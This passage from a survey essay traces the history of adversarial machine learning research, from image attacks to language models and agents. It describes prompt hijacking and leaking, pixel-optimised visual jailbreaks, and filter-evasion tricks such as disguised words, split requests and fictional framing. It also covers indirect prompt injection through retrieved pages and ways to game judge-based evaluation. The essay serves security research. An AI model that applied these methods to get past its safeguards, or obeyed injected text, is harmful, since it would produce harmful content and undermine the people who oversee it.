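They tested hijacking and leaking on 35 prompts from the examples OpenAI published for its customers. They added short handwritten attacks to each prompt, varying the wording, the characters separating the attack from the preceding text, and the model's settings. They mostly attacked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Hijacking succeeded about 59% of the time and leaking about 24%. Separators such as a row of dashes helped the attacker, presumably because they made the operator's instruction look finished.

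The attacks needed no gradients, no access to the model's weights and hardly any skill, which was much of the point. Weaker versions of GPT-3 were harder to hijack, possibly because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's instructions.

The success rates are only of historical interest, since they describe one model from 2022 with no defence in front of it. The two goals have stayed more relevant. They are also easier to study than most jailbreaks, because a researcher can check whether the model printed a chosen phrase by comparing two strings.

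### A picture that jailbreaks a model

The clearest link between the older work and attacks on language models was a 2023 talk at AdvML-Frontiers on the visual jailbreak paper by Xiangyu Qi, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues. A vision-language model accepts images, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts, so adding vision to a language model exposes it to the methods that researchers had spent a decade developing against image classifiers.

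A targeted attack on a classifier adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of one wrong label. Qi and colleagues adjusted them to raise the probability of a text instead. A language model writes one piece of a word at a time and gives every possible next piece a probability, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. A sentence of five pieces, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 3%. Raising each to 0.9 brings it to 59%. These probabilities depend smoothly on the pixels, so the attacker can follow the gradient, as in an attack on a classifier.

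The team used only 66 hateful sentences as targets when making the picture. They then showed it to MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, along with 40 harmful requests they had not used to make it. In the version of the paper published in 2024, the model complied with requests for attacks on a group's identity about 26% of the time when shown an ordinary picture. This rose to about 62% when each pixel could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and to about 79% with no limit on the changes.

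Surprisingly, a single picture worked on many different requests. The attack weakened the model's general tendency to refuse more than it taught the model to repeat the 66 sentences. That tendency was already weak, since the model complied with about half of the requests concerning violence or crime when shown an ordinary picture. Qi and colleagues also needed the model's gradients, and so its weights, which someone attacking a company's private model would not have.

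### Methods from software security

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, by Daniel Kang, Xuechen Li and colleagues, was a poster at the same workshop but drew on a different tradition. It argues that a model able to follow elaborate instructions behaves much like a computer running a program, so attackers can borrow methods that already work against programs.

Companies often used filters to catch objectionable requests to a model and objectionable answers from it. Kang and colleagues got past these filters in three ways. They disguised telltale words, much as spammers once did. They split a request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model join them, as some malicious software assembles itself only after a virus scan. They also described a fictional situation in which the forbidden task seemed to be a normal step, and compared this to running a program inside a simulated machine.

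They used these to obtain scams and hate speech from commercial models, and estimated that the text would probably cost less than paying people to write it. Papernot had found that most recent work on evading classifiers did not consider cost. It matters here because a fraudster may be better off with many cheap, mediocre messages than with a few excellent ones.

The visual attack is automatic and can be repeated exactly, but it requires the model's weights. Kang and colleagues' tricks work on a publicly available product, but someone has to think of them, and the company can block each one it learns about.

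### How the problem itself changed

An attacker can change a pixel from 150 to 151, and the gradient gives a fair idea of the effect. Words cannot be changed in such small steps. Gradients can still suggest which words to try, but the attacker has to test actual substitutions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an attack 20 tokens long, there are nearly a million ways to replace a single token. This is part of the reason people writing attacks by hand could compete with algorithms on text, which they never could on images.

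An image classifier's answer can be checked against a correct label, such as "stop sign". A harmful request to a language model has many possible replies, both acceptable and unacceptable. The model may agree to the request but supply nothing useful, or refuse but give away the important part in its explanation. Researchers have people or another model judge the replies, and either can be mistaken. The same success rate in two papers may therefore measure rather different things.

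Reported attack success rates for the same model can also differ depending on how many attempts they count. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Perhaps the most serious loss in the move to language models was the limit on the attacker's changes. In attacks on images, the limit ε kept an altered picture close to an original with a known label. A person attempting a jailbreak writes the whole prompt and has no original to stay close to. Qi and colleagues reported results with and without a limit, but a user attacking a model directly seems to have little reason to accept one. Without a limit, there is no obvious set of inputs for a certified defence to cover, which helps explain why proofs were harder to extend to language models than attacks were.

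The move to language models let researchers study systems that had millions of users and real attackers, which the earlier setting had lacked. But researchers also lost most of the ways they had been able to show that a claim was false.

### What the 2024 papers did about it

One response was to choose a smaller problem. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried only to stop a language model from helping someone make a bomb. This should be far easier than preventing every kind of harm, and success is simpler to judge. Even so, safety training, adversarial training, and filters on the model's input and output all failed against some attacks. A classifier that reads the whole conversation before deciding whether to block it did better, but it could be beaten too. The result is discouraging but useful, because a defence that fails on one forbidden topic is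 unlikely to work on hundreds.

*LLM-PIRATE* (Ramakrishna, Majmudar and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for **indirect prompt injection**, where the hostile instruction is in a document that the model retrieves. Perez and Ribeiro had studied direct injection, where the attacker types the instruction. The victim of an indirect attack may be the user, who asked an innocent question and never sees the text that misled the assistant. Assistants that read web pages or control home devices are exposed to indirect attacks.

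Two of the five papers in the strict count had less to do with attacks on language models than their titles suggest. *Advancing NLP Security by Leveraging LLMs as Adversarial Engines* (Srinivasan and two colleagues, 2024) proposed using language models as the attacker, to write natural-sounding text that fools other classifiers. In *Adversarial Databases Improve Success in Retrieval-based Large Language Models*, Wu, Koo and colleagues gave models reference material while they answered questions about kidney medicine. Even irrelevant passages from the Bible improved the scores of several models. "Adversarial" here means unhelpful, and the study involved no attack. Leaving both papers out would reduce the strict count for 2024 to three.

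The most widely presented paper of that year tested whether visual jailbreaks transfer from one model to another. If they do, an attacker can prepare an image on an open model and use it against a private one. This often works with image classifiers, and some text jailbreaks also transfer. Qi and colleagues had reported some transfer among three open models.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models at a much larger scale. They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built for the purpose, and optimised each picture to work on any harmful request. The pictures reliably jailbroke the models they were made for but almost never jailbroke others. Sharing a vision component or an underlying language model made little difference. Partial transfer appeared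 only between nearly identical models, such as two trained the same way on slightly different data, or one model at two stages of its training. Optimising a picture on a larger group of models that closely resembled the target improved transfer considerably.

The result is reassuring about only one kind of attack. A failure to find transfer also depends on how hard the researchers looked, and the history of broken image defences is a reason to be wary of trusting failed attacks. But these researchers were trying to make the attacks work and had no defence of their own to promote. The paper won a best paper award at one of the NeurIPS 2024 workshops, led to talks at AdvML-Frontiers and *Red Teaming GenAI*, and then appeared in ICLR's main track in 2025.

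### From models to agents

The organisers of the 2024 ICLR workshop on secure language models defined their subject broadly. ICLR lists security, transparency, ethics, bias, misinformation and sophisticated attacks among the workshop's concerns. Researchers could submit papers that were under review elsewhere, which suited a subject where results could be out of date within months.

The call for *Red Teaming GenAI* that December focused more on method, and the organisers particularly wanted quantitative tests. They counted harmful or discriminatory output, leaks of private data and breaches of copyright as flaws, so a successful attack no longer had to involve what a security researcher would call an intrusion. NeurIPS also scheduled the results of a competition for the same day.

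Attacks on language models raised a problem that image researchers had hardly faced. Benchmarks for generative models go out of date because developers tailor their models to them. A published list of forbidden questions, for example, loses its value once developers have trained their models to refuse those questions. An image benchmark that lets attackers change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on a fixed set of photographs stays as hard after five years as it was at first, provided the attacks improve along with the defenses.

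Other workshops that year addressed policy and social questions about the same models. ICML's workshop on the next generation of AI safety called for safeguards including content moderation and training methods, and noted that open and personalised models were widening the problem. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) set out to connect people working on AI safety with those working on fairness and accountability. The aim in 2017 was also to connect two fields, but one of them was computer security.

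The 2025 ICLR workshop on trust in language models was broader still. Its posters included an attack on code-completion tools and a defence against backdoors in text generation. Others covered a system for distributing the keys that give access to a model, which is ordinary security engineering, and how language models do addition, which doesn't involve an attacker.

By 2026 the organisers of Agents in the Wild had shifted their focus from models' text to their actions. An agent that reads a poisoned web page may send an email or delete a file, so the damage no longer depends on a person acting on the output. This makes indirect prompt injection much more serious, but also somewhat easier to score, because evaluators can check whether a file was deleted.

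Similar concerns appeared outside the three conferences, in a workshop scheduled for KDD in August 2026 with the same title as ICLR's from 2024. Its organisers described language models as core components of larger systems that explore data and support decisions, and wrote that using these systems in the open had exposed fundamental weaknesses.

### Images and proofs did not go away

AdvML-Frontiers had eight papers on certified defences in 2023 and, on the strict count, six on language models. While attention moved elsewhere, researchers were extending the guarantees of 2017 and 2018 to vision transformers, to groups of networks that vote on an answer, and to a network's stated confidence as well as its label. One paper covered attackers who may change a few inputs by any amount, whereas most earlier proofs had covered small changes to all of them.

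Some of the image work had also become more like security research. Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr gave a talk in 2023 on attackers who can only send queries to a classifier. Earlier papers had counted all queries equally. But if the classifier exists to catch forbidden content, a query it flags may get the attacker's account suspended, while other queries have little consequence. They designed attacks that were flagged between 1.5 and 7.3 times less often, but these usually needed many more unflagged queries.

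The 2020 ICLR organisers had hoped to see defences that keep a record of earlier queries. A poster by Ashish Hooda, Somesh Jha and colleagues presented a theory of the trade-off such defences make between catching attackers and disrupting honest users.

The 2024 call for AdvML-Frontiers also combined new topics with old ones. NeurIPS lists 20 topics, the first eight of which concern large multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. The other 12, including provable robustness and attacks in the physical world, are word for word from the 2022 list. The call dropped seven other topics from that list, including robustness inspired by the brain and a separate entry on certification. Organisers can easily leave an old topic in a call, so the 12 repeated topics are weaker evidence of continued interest than the eight papers on proofs.

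### New interests or new organisers?

Workshop titles changed much faster than the papers at AdvML-Frontiers did. This table counts the workshops listed earlier that have language models, generative AI or agents in their titles.

| Year | Workshops on the list | With such a title |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026, held by 7 October | 3 | 2 |
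| 2026, planned for December | 3 | 2 |

Demand for workshops on language models was probably higher than the three titles from 2024 suggest. NeurIPS (2024) reported many strong proposals on the subject for that year's 56 workshops but could not accept them all, partly because it wanted a balance of topics. It also held at least two workshops in the area that are not on the list, SoLaR and *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*.

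Most of these workshops had new organisers. The workshop on secure language models and *Red Teaming GenAI* had 16 organising places between them, none held by an organiser of AdvML-Frontiers in 2022 or 2024. NeurIPS lists Bo Li as an organiser of the red-teaming workshop, which leaves one link to the workshops of 2017 to 2021. Most of the change in workshop names therefore came from new teams.

Three of the six papers in the strict count for 2023 had an author who had already been active in these workshops. Prateek Mittal, who had worked on federated learning attacks in 2018 and, in 2022, on what a defender knows about an attack, co-wrote two of them. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote the third. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, who went on to organise AdvML-Frontiers, had shared an award at the first workshop for a certified defence, and each had a paper in the broad count.

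So established researchers changed their subject while newcomers arrived with their own. The paper by Schaeffer and colleagues makes these two changes hard to separate. Its 16 authors include Sanmi Koyejo, who has helped organise AdvML-Frontiers since 2022. They presented it at five NeurIPS workshops in one week, including the two on agents and social responsibility, so adding up the papers from all five would count it five times.

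## Did the workshops change how the two communities work?

Researchers in machine learning and security had more contact after 2017 than before, and organisers of the early workshops later founded a conference for both groups. It is uncertain how much of this the workshops caused, because the subject was growing quickly anyway. A gap also remained between research on attacks and what attackers do. A prominent paper on that gap grew out of a seminar for 24 invited people rather than a workshop.

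If the workshops had joined the two fields, there would probably be papers with authors from both, clear threat models, tests on deployed systems and a lasting shared venue. All of these exist to some degree, but each could have other causes.

### Papers by authors from both fields

Teams with members from both communities are easy to find. Athalye and Carlini, who both took part in the 2017 workshop, published *Obfuscated Gradients* the next summer with David Wagner, a security researcher. They may have met through the workshop, but people who work on the same attacks can meet in many other ways.

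Researchers from the two communities also worked together before 2017, for example on Goodfellow's 2016 paper at CCS. Hiring probably mattered more than any workshop, since Google Brain employed both Carlini and Papernot by 2018, and colleagues have more chances to write together than people who meet at a one-day workshop.

The volume of research was rising too. In the conference talk *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) counted 1,549 papers at the four leading security venues from 2019 to 2021, of which 88 (about 6%) were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. With that much work at security's main conferences, mixed teams would have formed without any help from NeurIPS or ICML.

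### A separate conference

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8–10 February 2023. Its programme chairs were Papernot, an organiser of three of the early workshops, and Patrick McDaniel, a host of the 2017 meeting in Palo Alto.

In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the conference's first call for papers, Papernot (2022) wrote that it would help to develop "a unified, coherent scientific community". Workshops had pursued much the same aim for five years, and he evidently thought more was needed. He did not say why workshops were not enough, but the conference's rules suggest some reasons. Authors had up to 12 pages instead of the usual four to six, reviewers had about 11 weeks instead of two, and an accepted paper counted as a publication. The conference also does not have to compete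 for a place at NeurIPS or ICML every year.

Some workshop rules came from security research. Authors could submit papers that organise what is known about a topic, a format used at security conferences, and could warn companies about flaws while their papers were under review.

Papernot gave the workshops some of the credit for bringing the community together. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, he described a community "we started putting together at workshops and machine learning and security conferences" that now had its own venue. This is a founder's recollection, but the overlap in people supports it.

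SaTML reached its fourth edition in March 2026, held in Munich with Konrad Rieck and Rachel Cummings as programme chairs, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). Neither had organised the 2017, 2018 or 2020 workshops, so the conference no longer depends on its founders.

SaTML may also have drawn security researchers away from the workshops, since organising a conference takes a lot of time. But few of the workshop organisers were security researchers even in 2021, a year before SaTML's call for papers, so SaTML can explain only part of the decline.

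### What practitioners reported

Researchers had known for some time that companies were doing little about these attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their models or respond to an attack.

Kathrin Grosse's 2022 AdvML-Frontiers paper, *Why do so?*, was based on a larger survey. A later version, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), describes the method. Grosse and colleagues sent an anonymous 32-question questionnaire first to their own contacts and then to members of online communities for people who work with machine learning. The 139 participants were unpaid and came from at least 26 countries.

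Twenty-four of the 139 respondents (17%) said that someone had bypassed an AI system at their workplace. They were asked to describe what happened.

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Inputs that misled a model | 3 |
| Sabotaged training data or retraining | 2 |
| Data breaches, possibly unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
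| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Even the first five cases may not all count. Two were about self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had done it on purpose. The third was about job applicants who spammed a recruitment system. In the most detailed case, workers labelling training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or did the job badly. This is literally data poisoning, but an unhappy employee can do it without any optimisation method.

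Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents which security problems worried them most, before naming any attack. They counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of ordinary security problems, and 52 of data problems, such as leaks or the difficulty of sharing data safely. Half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely.

The most common argument against worrying about data poisoning was that no outsider could reach the training data. This is reasonable for a company that runs its own clinical studies, but much less so for one that collects pictures from the web, as the *Sleeper Agent* attack showed.

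The questionnaire included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, to check whether respondents would call anything relevant. They rated it significantly lower than the real attacks, although some still said it concerned them.

The sample probably overstates how much practitioners know and care. One of the online communities was for users of an adversarial robustness toolkit. The 29% of respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were also more worried. But a company may never notice a successful attack, so the five cases are not a reliable estimate of how often attacks happen.

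### A week at Dagstuhl

Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, hosts week-long seminars by invitation. Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* lists 24 participants in a seminar on 10–15 July 2022, including five from companies: Facebook, Google, Huawei, NortonLifeLock and Robust Intelligence. Carlini and Biggio were two of the seminar's four organisers.

Grosse presented the survey at the start of the Dagstuhl seminar. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues recall in the slides for their talk that participants from industry kept saying "Real attackers guess". A week after the seminar, Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi began examining whether real attackers ever compute gradients. They wrote a paper on the question with four others, three of whom had also been at Dagstuhl, and presented it at the first SaTML.

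AdvML-Frontiers met on 22 July, a week after the seminar ended, with the same survey on its programme. The survey led to a joint paper through the seminar, not the workshop. The comparison is not quite fair, because an opening talk to 24 people who have a week to discuss it is more likely to lead to a joint paper than one workshop paper among 53. Dagstuhl also lists later papers under the heading "Impacts", while the ICML workshop's website has no such list, so similar results from the workshop could easily have gone unrecorded.

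The Dagstuhl list has four entries but only three papers, because *Real Attackers* is on it twice. The other two are *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and a study of practitioners' views on the European AI Act. Only two of the poisoning paper's nine authors were at the seminar, so the paper might well have appeared without it.

*Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022), the seminar's report, also records the conclusions of four working groups. One group asked why so much research uses the same old image collections and so little uses real systems, and it blamed the incentives. Testing a company's product without permission can lead to legal trouble, and getting permission can take months. If the test finds a flaw, the company repairs it, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment or try to improve on it. The group pointed to four papers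 on attacks against real systems, none of which had reached 60 citations.

A one-day workshop can do little about these incentives. Its organisers can invite papers about real systems, as the ICLR organisers did in 2020, but they cannot make companies cooperate or make the results count for more in researchers' careers.

### Looking for adversarial examples in use

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) combined a survey of research with cases from industry. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

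They then examined a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The system classifies images of web pages and sends the ones it is unsure about to human analysts. In July 2022 it was unsure about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers looked through these pages one by one and stopped after about 4,600, when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

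The 100 pages used simple tricks. The most common were an altered style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and a cropped image (20), and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers had probably guessed what would work, although nobody can prove this from the pages alone.

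The search could have missed sophisticated attacks for two reasons. It covered only pages where the detector's result was uncertain, whereas a highly successful attack would have led the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, and the adversarial examples in most image research are designed to look normal. The study is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks and that these tricks work, but weaker evidence that no attackers use more sophisticated methods.

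In a 2021 competition, contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the one that had sent the detectors the fewest queries won.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

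Most researchers would call the first attack the most efficient because it needed the fewest queries. The third or fourth may have made more financial sense for a criminal. The elapsed time somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the winners waited to see how their rivals were doing.

One of the Dagstuhl working groups had reached nearly the opposite conclusion that summer. Its members agreed that the number of queries was a useful measure of difficulty in most situations, and that researchers should usually leave out costs that are hard to quantify. Two of them, David Freeman of Facebook and Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock, then co-wrote *Real Attackers*. Both positions are defensible, since query counts are easy to compare between papers but are a poor measure of what an attack costs.

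### Whose habits changed?

Apruzzese and colleagues also read the 88 papers from security conferences. Of these, 63% tested on image data, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusions, and 20% ran experiments on real systems. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of those included the cost of people's time.

Security researchers, who might be expected to insist on realistic attackers, had reviewed and accepted these papers. The share of the papers that used images is at least as high as at the early workshops, though the counting rules differ. By this measure the two fields had grown closer, but partly because security researchers had taken up the standard problems of machine learning. The workshops could have contributed to that, as could convenience, since image collections are free and malware collections are hard to share.

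Threat models had become common, but papers used their terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper in which a "white-box" attacker knows the model's design, weights and training data, and another in which a "white-box" attacker does not know the training data. A third paper calls nearly the same attacker as the second "gray-box". Readers comparing success rates across the three could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers recommend dropping the terms and stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system.

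The whole system matters because the model is seldom an attacker's only obstacle. To post spam on Facebook, for example, an attacker has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a classifier examines the content. An attacker who is blocked usually cannot tell which check was responsible. Most research papers skip these earlier checks and start with the classifier.

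Companies may have good reason to give adversarial examples low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that calculating an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing in common for a defender to recognise. He also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when many attacks of more common kinds already succeed. The usual answer is that a capable attacker may turn up later, and that a defence should not rely on attackers being lazy. But a company with a limited budget can accept that answer and still deal with the more common threats first.

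*Real Attackers* has influenced how some researchers describe the attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds directly to its argument. The main attack uses gradients to find promising changes to a file, but the paper also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It argues that outsiders can neither see such a detector's gradients nor freely send it queries, so resource-intensive defences against these attacks bring little benefit.

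Researchers are still studying how much the two groups differ. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is based on user studies, and its first questionnaire covers whether participants have encountered a security problem in a machine learning project and how serious it was. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked companies similar questions in 2020.

### Harder problems after 2022

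People at the centre of the workshops also had doubts. In 2021 Tramèr gave a talk called *Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?*, and slides by Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack and defend real systems. Carlini noted that malware attackers can send almost no queries and do not know what the detector measures, and that limits on pixel changes are irrelevant to malware. He cared less about whether a defence was robust than about whether "we learn something new".

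The move to language models probably did more for realistic testing than any workshop's call for papers, because anyone can type a prompt into a commercial product. But it did not make the results easier to interpret, according to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), a position paper by Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr that ICML published in 2026. They argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may achieve little.

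Some of their reasons, such as the lack of a limit on the attacker's changes, came up in the discussion of jailbreaks above. Others concern measurement. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. A defence that filters replies with a similar model will block just the replies that the judge would have marked as harmful, so it will score almost perfectly even if it misses every harmful reply that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a team that repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system.

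Rando and colleagues mark which of seven difficulties each of six research areas faces. Poisoning and backdoors face all seven. Jailbreaks, prompt injection and making a model forget part of its training data face six each. Working out whether a particular text was in the training data faces three, the fewest of any area.

Some researchers want to release models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes, an aim that *Self-Destructing Models* brought to AdvML-Frontiers in 2022. This new problem gives the attacker more power than almost any earlier one, because the attacker can change the model's weights as well as its input. That would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone allowed to retrain it could teach it to be wrong.

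The pessimism may go too far, since some attacks on agents are easy to score. The older problems were also clear in large part because they left things out. Changes to an image within a limit of 8/255 are easy to study because the problem doesn't include accounts, a budget or an analyst who reads the uncertain cases.

The two criticisms of the field therefore conflict. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to study whole systems and count all the costs, while Rando and colleagues show how quickly results become impossible to compare when the system is large, private and always changing. The 2025 malware study suggests that researchers can sometimes study a whole system and still get comparable results, because it tested a detector in actual use that either caught a file or missed it. But the study required access to a production system, which the Dagstuhl group had pointed out is hard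 to get.
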